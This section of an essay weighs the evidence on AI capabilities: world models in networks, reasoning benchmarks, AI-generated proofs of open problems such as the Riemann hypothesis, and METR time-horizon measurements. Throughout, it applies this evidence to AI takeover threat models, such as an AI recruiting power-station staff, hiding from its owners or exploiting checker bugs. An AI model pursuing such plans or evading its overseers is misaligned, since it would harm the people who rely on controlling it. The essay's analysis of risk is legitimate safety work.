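Researchers can use board games to test whether a network has an inner model of its subject. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves. It still did so when the researchers removed from its training every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, so it can't have been recalling games.

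The researchers then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was right about 98% of the time. A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour. The first network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This meets the test in the table above, because the network's internal activity tracks the board and affects its output.

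Other networks learn much less accurate internal models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York and found that it nearly always proposed valid turns. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, the map contained impossible streets, and the network performed badly when it had to handle detours. A network can therefore perform very well in familiar conditions with an incoherent model of the world, but an AI attempting a takeover would face many unfamiliar conditions.

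Large language models are harder to examine. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. They replaced parts of the model with components that are easier to interpret, then tracked how those components influenced one another.

In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, components associated with the word "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those components, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. It still produced one word at a time, but it had chosen the rhyme in advance. This undermines the common argument that a system that predicts the next word can't plan, although planning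 a line of verse is far simpler than planning a takeover.

The same researchers studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the answer while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation resembled what people write about addition but did not match how the model had calculated the answer. Bender's description fits the explanation fairly well, but not the calculation.

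A commenter under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that an earlier paper, which Bender co-wrote, said no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Few people would now defend that prediction, though Claude is not a pure language model in that sense because it has had further training.

These methods have serious limits. The Anthropic researchers said that their tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the simplified components only approximate the real model. Researchers have found some calculations that are clearly neither copying nor counting word patterns, but they cannot yet say what proportion of a model's work such calculations make up.

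### Altered problems and leaked tests

The sceptics' best evidence comes from tests where a small change in a question leads to a large drop in performance. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates. They filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question, and called the result GSM-Symbolic. A pupil who understood the method should do equally well on every version. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from version to version.

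Some of this variation is what chance would produce. A model that gets 80% of questions right will score differently on different sets of 100, with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=4\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The strongest models also lost very little from the change of names and numbers. Scores fell further when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one question, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. One small model lost about 65 percentage points on questions like this, and o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, lost about 17.

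A drop of 65 points seems too large to excuse by saying that irrelevant details also mislead people, especially pupils in exams, who expect every number to matter. That would excuse only a few errors. Models in 2024, particularly small ones, relied heavily on the usual form of a question. But the result is poor evidence that the best models of 2026 cannot reason, since they prove theorems that no one had proved before. They may still be easy to distract, which might help someone trying to stop a hostile AI.

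Test questions can also leak into the training data, which is called contamination. Popular benchmarks are especially vulnerable because copies of them are all over the internet, and Carlini and colleagues found that repetition makes text much easier to extract. To see how much contamination inflated scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old ones tended to drop more. The leading models' scores dropped little or not at all.

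Contests with new questions every year offer another check on memorisation. In spring 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave several models the problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad just after their release. One model earned about 25% of the marks and the others less than 5%, although the same models did very well on older contests that only asked for a final number. These results seemed to seriously weaken claims that the models could reason. Skuse reports that models from Google and OpenAI then solved five of the six new problems at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

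Contamination is still a good reason to distrust a high score on an old public benchmark. But it can't explain correct answers to questions written after a model was trained, let alone a proof that didn't exist anywhere before the model produced it.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models (language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer). The researchers used four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

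On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty both kinds failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning models wrote less working, even though they had room to write more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n-1$ moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. In a reply, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that models could not write out the longest solutions within the length limit. He also noticed that some river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the test had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. When he asked for a short program instead of a list of moves for the fifteen-disc puzzle, several models wrote one correctly.

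The reply is right about the impossible puzzles, but it doesn't explain why the models also failed with around ten discs, where the list of moves would have fitted. Small errors may account for some of those failures, because one wrong move failed the whole attempt. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would complete all 1,023 without a mistake only 36% of the time. A person working without paper would probably do worse.

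Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. This is the most awkward result for defenders of the models. The Apple researchers suggest that the Tower of Hanoi is common on the internet and that river crossings of this size are not. If so, the model's skill depended on how often the puzzle appeared in its training data, much as the parrot view implies.

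The models in the Apple study are now several generations old, and the researchers did not let them run programs. A 2026 agent with a command line can write a program for any of the four puzzles, run it and check the result. It would have the same tools in an attempted takeover, but programs help less with a long task that has no known procedure and no quick way to check each step, such as winning over the staff of a power station.

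## Whether AI systems produce new knowledge

A correct proof of a statement that nobody had proved before cannot be a copy. Open problems in mathematics are therefore a much stronger test of the claim that AI systems only regurgitate existing material than school exercises or old exam questions. Mathematicians can also usually agree on whether a proof is correct, which makes the results easier to judge than a poem or a business plan.

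### The loophole and the Erdős problems

A model can solve an open problem without producing new knowledge. A problem is open if the people who work on it know of no solution, but one may still exist in an obscure journal, in another language or as a remark in a paper about something else. A model trained on far more text than any mathematician has read could have come across it.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than 1,000 problems. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which was useful but not a discovery.

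Sceptics can also say that a model only combines known ideas. This objection is harder to rule out but less damaging, because most human proofs do the same. The test is whether specialists had missed that the ideas fit together, and at least one Erdős result of 2026 passes it. Liam Price, an Englishman with no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve problem 1196. Nature reports that the strategy surprised specialists, unlike earlier AI solutions.

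### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026, a team of eleven ran the first round of First Proof, a test that closes most of the loophole. They took ten lemmas (small results on the way to a larger theorem) from papers they had written but not yet released, and invited anyone to try to prove them within a week. The team already had proofs, but no training data could have contained them.

OpenAI's model produced five proofs that seemed correct. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia produced six, though experts disagreed about one. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, AI at least partially solved as many as eight of the ten problems. Publicly available models proved only two in the team's own trials, and groups that had several models check one another's work added just one more.

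It is less clear how much people helped. Google said there was "absolutely no human intervention", but the team could not verify this and decided to run the models itself in the second round. Checking the answers was also hard. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the good proofs. Some wrong proofs cited a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is. Others had a fatal mistake buried in a long, dull calculation.

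Proving eight of the ten lemmas is strong evidence that models can do more than copy. But the lemmas were small results that the team had already proved, so they are weak evidence of whether models can solve problems that no one has been able to solve.

### Points at distance one

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a flat surface. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

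A square grid with a spacing of one unit is an obvious start. A point inside the grid has four neighbours at distance one, so $n$ points give about $2n$ pairs. A cleverer choice is to count pairs at distance 5. Each inside point then has 12 partners, four along its row and column and eight more that are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Shrinking the whole grid fivefold turns the distance 5 into 1, and there are now about $6n$ pairs. Some distances do better still. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways,

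$$1105=4^2+33^2=9^2+32^2=12^2+31^2=23^2+24^2,$$

so each inside point has 32 partners at distance $\sqrt{1105}$, which makes about $16n$ pairs.

With larger grids and better distances, the number of pairs grows faster than any fixed multiple of $n$, but only just. It is roughly $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ for some constant $c$, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. If $u(n)$ is the largest possible number of pairs, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, however small,

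$$u(n)<n^{1+\varepsilon}\quad\text{once } n \text{ is large enough.}$$

The model's counterexample disproves this. For some fixed positive $\varepsilon$, there are arrangements with more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for arbitrarily large values of $n$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.01, for instance, a large enough arrangement would have more pairs than every grid with the same number of points, by any chosen factor.

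The grid needs only facts about sums of two squares. The counterexample was new, but it uses existing ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) explains that most mathematicians thought the known construction was about as good as possible, so they tried to prove the conjecture, and people with the right background had no particular reason to work on it.

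### The results of August to October 2026

In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-open problems, each costing about $2,000 in computing. In September, its internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

OpenAI released 372 results at once on 6 October, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He lists about a dozen that could each have been the result of the year in some field. People seem to have helped little with the proofs themselves. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt.

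One result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. A direct calculation on $n$ measurements takes about $n^2$ steps. Since the 1960s, programmers have used a method that takes about $n\log n$, which for a million measurements means roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion. Nobody had found a method that grew more slowly. OpenAI's takes about

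$$n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$$

steps, give or take a few nines. For a million measurements, the change in the exponent saves less than a trillionth of the work, so no engineer will care. It is still new knowledge, because it shows that $n\log n$ is not the limit. Another of the October papers does the same for multiplying whole numbers.

Some of the October results came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs. Somebody first has to write the proof in Lean's language, spelling out every step. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from fixed logical rules. Other October results had no certificate, and when they appeared, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

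Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the statements OpenAI proved. The conjecture is, roughly, that fast programs cannot find even slightly better approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz found the paper's citations often irrelevant and its writing so bad that she needed an AI to read it. But she also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which counts against the view that AI systems only repeat their training data.

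### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same August, staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain values, the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it made progress on the related problem of what share of the zeros can be proved to lie on that line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude, building on earlier work, raised the figure to 67.2%.

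The hypothesis matters because the zeros control how prime numbers are spread out. If each whole number $x$ had an independent $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime, we would expect about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, which is only about 38,000 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate for primes up to $n$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt n$, about what chance would produce.

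On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. People helped a great deal with this one. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for weeks, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes what each contributed. The proof is based on a method Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. That method needs polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, and nobody knew what that should mean for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this vanishing with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

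Alpöge published no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean code. A written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, volunteers had checked the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
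2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, and not a similar one with a changed definition.
4. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accept the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The fourth check addresses the most serious worry about Lean, that an AI might exploit a bug in the checker. Such bugs have existed, and some once allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. A proof that exploited a flaw in one kernel would be unlikely to get past several others. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed.

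On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed every check, including those by six different kernels.

Two days before that, Anthropic and then OpenAI had each released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Mathematicians have regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that Anthropic's version is slightly stronger. Two companies did this on the same day, so the ability is not limited to one model or one gifted mathematician.

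### How the systems find proofs

The companies keep most details of their training secret, but the basic method is well known. A model makes many attempts, an automatic check picks out the good ones, and reinforcement learning makes such attempts more common.

Many attempts help because a problem needs only one correct proof. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

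$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that finds a correct proof once in 1,000 tries has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000. Without a checker, this would be nearly worthless, because somebody would have to read all 5,000 attempts to find the about five correct proofs. The proof checker Lean can reject the incorrect ones overnight.

The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes a strategy, Lean checks each step, and the agent uses only what passes. It solved nine open Erdős problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve relies on scoring instead. It writes programs that construct mathematical objects, such as arrangements of points, then keeps and varies the programs whose objects score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result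 in 36 of 67 problems and slightly improved on it in 23 others.

The check can also grade the model's attempts in reinforcement learning. This training needs no human solutions to imitate, so the model can in principle become better than the people whose writing it first learned from. It works only if some attempts succeed, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Developers therefore need problems near the limit of what the model can already do.

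This also explains why the results came so suddenly. A model that succeeds once in a million tries looks useless, but if it improves to one in a thousand, it can solve open problems as long as someone pays for the attempts.

### Secret training data

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it, because they cannot search its training data and companies rarely publish the full record of what people typed. He concludes that the claim that models reason fails Karl Popper's test for science because no possible observation could refute it. He asks companies to publish the training code, the data, the model and the transcript for any discovery they attribute to AI. He also describes how honest people can be misled into announcing that a result is new when the model outputs a statement that it searched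 and found nothing.

Mossel wrote this in June, before the autumn's results, and it was a fair warning after the mistake over the ten Erdős problems. But the argument is flawed, because people can refute the claim that a proof is new by producing an older one, as they did with the Erdős problems, and they don't need the training data to do that. Mathematicians have had 167 years to notice a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a million-dollar prize as an incentive, so it is very hard to believe that one went unnoticed in a training set. First Proof used lemmas whose proofs no company could have had.

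Part of Mossel's argument still holds. Without transcripts, outsiders can't measure how much people contributed. Rumours about the origins of the Navier–Stokes proof circulated among mathematicians before OpenAI announced it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations, but a denial doesn't give others a record to examine. A new and correct proof rules out copying, but it doesn't show how the model found it or whether "reasoning" is the right word for what happened inside the network.

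### Human guidance

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus calls the result truly amazing but thinks current AI could not have produced it alone. The failed attempt in August gives this view some support, though the model may have improved between August and November. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is unsure how much credit should go to Alpöge's skill and how much to his access to better models and more computing power, but concludes "surely some of both".

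Marcus is probably right about the Riemann hypothesis. His objection is weaker as a general limit on AI, because the October results seem to have needed an expert mainly to choose the question. Choosing the question matters for a takeover, where nobody would hand the AI a well-posed problem. But the human share of the work seems to be shrinking fast, since in February the open question was whether models could prove minor lemmas.

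### Low-hanging fruit

The article on Schneier on Security divides AI's successes up to August into two groups. Some were counterexamples, which are hard to find but sometimes easy to check. Others applied known techniques to problems where no expert had thought of using them. The article calls both "relatively low-hanging fruit for AI" because neither required an extensive new theory, and says true novelty is still largely beyond these systems. It acknowledges that making an unexpected connection is a form of creativity, and predicts that AI will manage the deeper kind sooner rather than later.

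This was a good description of the summer's results, but those results were also selected, since companies announce the problems that their models solve. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) asks how many attempts lay behind OpenAI's ten successes in August, which the company did not disclose. A model could fail at 99% of famous problems and still solve enough of them for a press release.

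The Riemann hypothesis is much less open to this complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people had spent decades naming it as the sign to watch for, so it was not picked afterwards because it turned out to be easy. The result was also a proof rather than a counterexample.

It is harder to say whether AI has built a new theory. Two days after the announcement, Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but by then hardly anyone could have found them in 17 million lines. The chain of theta lifts looks like a new idea attached to an old method. Moshkovitz's "completely new" code is a better candidate, though she suspects that a more natural proof exists. The claim that AI can only recombine existing ideas looks weak, but AI does not yet seem to have founded a field of mathematics.

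### Proof without understanding

Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, objects for a different reason. He calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and says its product is human understanding. Machines produce theorems and proofs easily, but somebody still has to decide which definitions and questions are worthwhile. In August he saw no system doing that, though he knows of nothing that would prevent one from doing so.

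De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something people cannot understand and share is not a proof. In late November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole Riemann argument. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

There are good reasons to hold this view of what mathematics is for. If knowledge requires somebody who understands it, the proof was not yet fully knowledge on the day it appeared. But this does not support the claim that AI systems only regurgitate existing work, because a proof is not copied just because nobody understands it. The view also has little bearing on danger, since an AI that discovers a way into a computer system can use it whether or not any person understands how it works.

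Collas's remark about choosing is more relevant to takeover. In nearly all these cases, people supplied the question, and it had a precise standard for a correct answer. An AI seeking power would have to decide for itself what to work on and what counts as success.

### From proofs to plans

Marcus stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines that people wrote over many years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing like them. He compares the result with the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to much else.

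Yudkowsky expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. The two agree that success depends on testing but disagree about how much of what matters can be tested.

The answer differs among the abilities a takeover might require. An AI looking for security holes can attack a private copy of the software any number of times and get a clear result each time, much as in mathematics. AI research is partly similar, because a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, though large experiments are slow and expensive. Designing a weapon usually takes physical experiments, which are slower still and need people or robots to carry them out. Plans that depend on what people will do are the least like mathematics. An AI could test them on simulated people, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

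Failure also matters more when an AI has to act in the world. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries can settle an open problem, because its failures use up only computing power. An AI with the same success rate at recruiting the staff of a power station would almost certainly fail the first time, and somebody might report it, which would put others on their guard.

The mathematics of 2026 shows that AI systems can produce something new, but it is weak evidence that they could carry out an original plan that has to work at the first attempt. In First Proof, for example, the problems had no automatic check, and the models submitted many more wrong proofs than correct ones, all written with the same confidence.

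## How long AI agents can work alone and how good their judgement is

An agent that runs a company or hides from its owners has to get most things right the first time, unlike a model that searches for a proof, and it has to keep doing so for months without anyone stepping in. All three routes to takeover depend on such long unsupervised work. The most widely used measurements of it come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

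### How METR measures a time horizon

METR grades tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

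1. Collect tasks. The original 170 were mostly about programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a script. An eight-hour task asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a tool that tests trading strategies.
2. Time skilled people on them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.
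3. Run each model on the same tasks, typically eight times per task. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

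Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task of length $t$, $h$ is its 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls. When $t=h$, the formula gives exactly one half. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes $\beta$ about 0.86. A model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about two hours at 80%.

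People often misread the measure. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, regardless of how long the AI takes. It doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person could do in that time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that many people who share METR's chart imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers, although the chart's tasks come from software engineering.

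### The update of November 2026

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that the record was about five hours in January 2026, when Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks and too few long ones were left to distinguish a very good model from an even better one.

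METR therefore added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The 2025 paper put it at seven months, or slightly more than threefold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

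### How solid the numbers are

The human timings are probably the weakest part of the method. METR estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Some tasks have no usable timing, often because too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's previous suite use an expert's estimate instead of a measurement. METR's own comparison suggests that 80% of such estimates are accurate to within a factor of four.

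These errors make the best models look better than they are, since the longest tasks on the list rank there partly because somebody overestimated their length. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. But METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that counting those failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

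The choice of curve also has odd effects. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. It had actually failed a few of these easy tasks, which flattened the curve so that it crossed 50% success at a longer task length.

METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of this. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original suite fell in the range that decided the leading models' horizons, so one or two lucky successes could noticeably change a result. A company could also train its model on the topics of those tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but a few tasks could still change a result a great deal. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7.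 Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is mostly noise from a small sample.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If one model has horizon $h_1$ and another, released $\Delta$ months later, has horizon $h_2$, the doubling time is

$$T=\Delta\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(h_2/h_1)}.$$

If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, both horizons would be doubled, but the doubling time $T$ would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, from 29 November, supports this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would change a 27-hour horizon to 12 or 62 hours.

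An error that grew with task length would distort the measured growth rate. If METR tended to find unusually good people for the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but if anything their result makes the earlier part of it less impressive and the recent part more so.

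### From half the time to nearly always

A success rate of 50% is convenient for measurement and useless for most serious work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to convert it into other rates. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

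$$p(t)=0.5^{\,t/h}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares an AI agent's chance of completing it, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the length that the agent can manage with probability $p$, multiply the 50% horizon by $\ln p/\ln 0.5$. For the 27-hour horizon,

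$$27\times\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 8.7\ \text{hours},\qquad 27\times\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.39\ \text{hours},$$

so an agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time at 8.7 hours and 99% of the time at only about 23 minutes. A plan that would take a person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, is 37 half-lives long. The agent would complete it in one run about once in 140 billion attempts.

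Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It can be written as

$$p(t)=0.5^{\,(t/h)^{k}},$$

where $k=1$ gives Ord's model and a smaller $k$ means that the failure rate drops as the task goes on. For AI agents, $k$ came out at about 0.6. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts the correction. One possible reason for the decline is that an agent that has survived the first few hours has probably understood the task. Another, which Ord had raised in the original paper, is that some tasks are easier per hour than others, and the easy ones make up more and more of those that the agent is still getting right.

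The three formulas agree at 50% and differ enormously elsewhere. The table applies each of them to a 27-hour horizon.

| Formula | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success | Chance of completing a 1,000-hour plan in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 1 in 140 billion |
| Falling failure rate ($k=0.6$) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 1 in 430 |
| METR's logistic curve ($\beta=0.86$) | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 1 in 23 |

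The last column mainly shows how little we can infer about very long plans from the 50% horizon. It includes both 1 in 23 and 1 in 140 billion, which, as chances of an AI taking over, would be the difference between a frightening risk and one not worth discussing. The column shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because METR's previous suite had no tasks over 30 hours and nobody has tested these curves anywhere near 1,000 hours.

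The middle column is more useful, because all three formulas give a 99% horizon below half an hour. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", and the data don't show which formula is right. Hamilton argues that METR's curve creates an "illusion of perfection" on short tasks, where even good systems still make some random errors. If so, the true figure is probably at the lower end. An agent that could work for a week but had only a 99% chance of getting through the next few minutes without failing would be poorly suited to conspiracy, since a careless message could expose it at any time.

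People also fail at long tasks, but their success rate seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ for people is about 0.37. At that value, a person with the same 27-hour horizon would complete the 1,000-hour plan about 7% of the time, roughly 30 times as often as the agent. Ord suggested in his original paper that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he warned that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

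### Checking, retrying and working in parallel

Nobody would carry out a six-month project in one attempt without looking back. Suppose an agent splits the 1,000 hours into 100 stages of ten hours each. Under the constant-failure model, it completes a stage with probability $0.5^{10/27}$, or about 77%. Now suppose that a perfect check follows every stage and that the agent can attempt each stage up to five times. The chance of finishing the whole plan becomes

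$$\bigl[\,1-(1-0.77)^{5}\,\bigr]^{100}\approx 94\%.$$

This takes only about 30% more work than a single flawless run, because most stages succeed on the first or second attempt. The same agent has gone from almost no chance of success to a very good one without becoming more capable.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the check is. The chance of finishing falls to about 22% if the check lets through one failed attempt in twenty, and to 0.3% if it lets through one in five. An agent that writes software can often get a nearly perfect check by running tests, but it has no such check for whether a new recruit is trustworthy or whether the authorities have noticed an unusual electricity bill. Some stages also can't be repeated, such as approaching a recruit who then goes to the police.

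The calculation is also a little too generous, because METR's agents can already test their work during an attempt, and the 27 hours include any benefit from that. Kwa and colleagues attributed much of the growth in horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. The measured horizon leaves out help from outside the attempt, such as a fresh copy that reviews the work or a second team that starts again from the last sound stage.

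Running copies in parallel helps too, as it does in the search for proofs. But copies of the same model are not independent. Repeated runs of one AI on one task resemble each other more than chance would predict, and Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for this in their statistics. If one copy misunderstands an instruction, others often will too. A person or a system also still has to pick the successful attempt, which again requires judgement.

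### Judgement without an answer key

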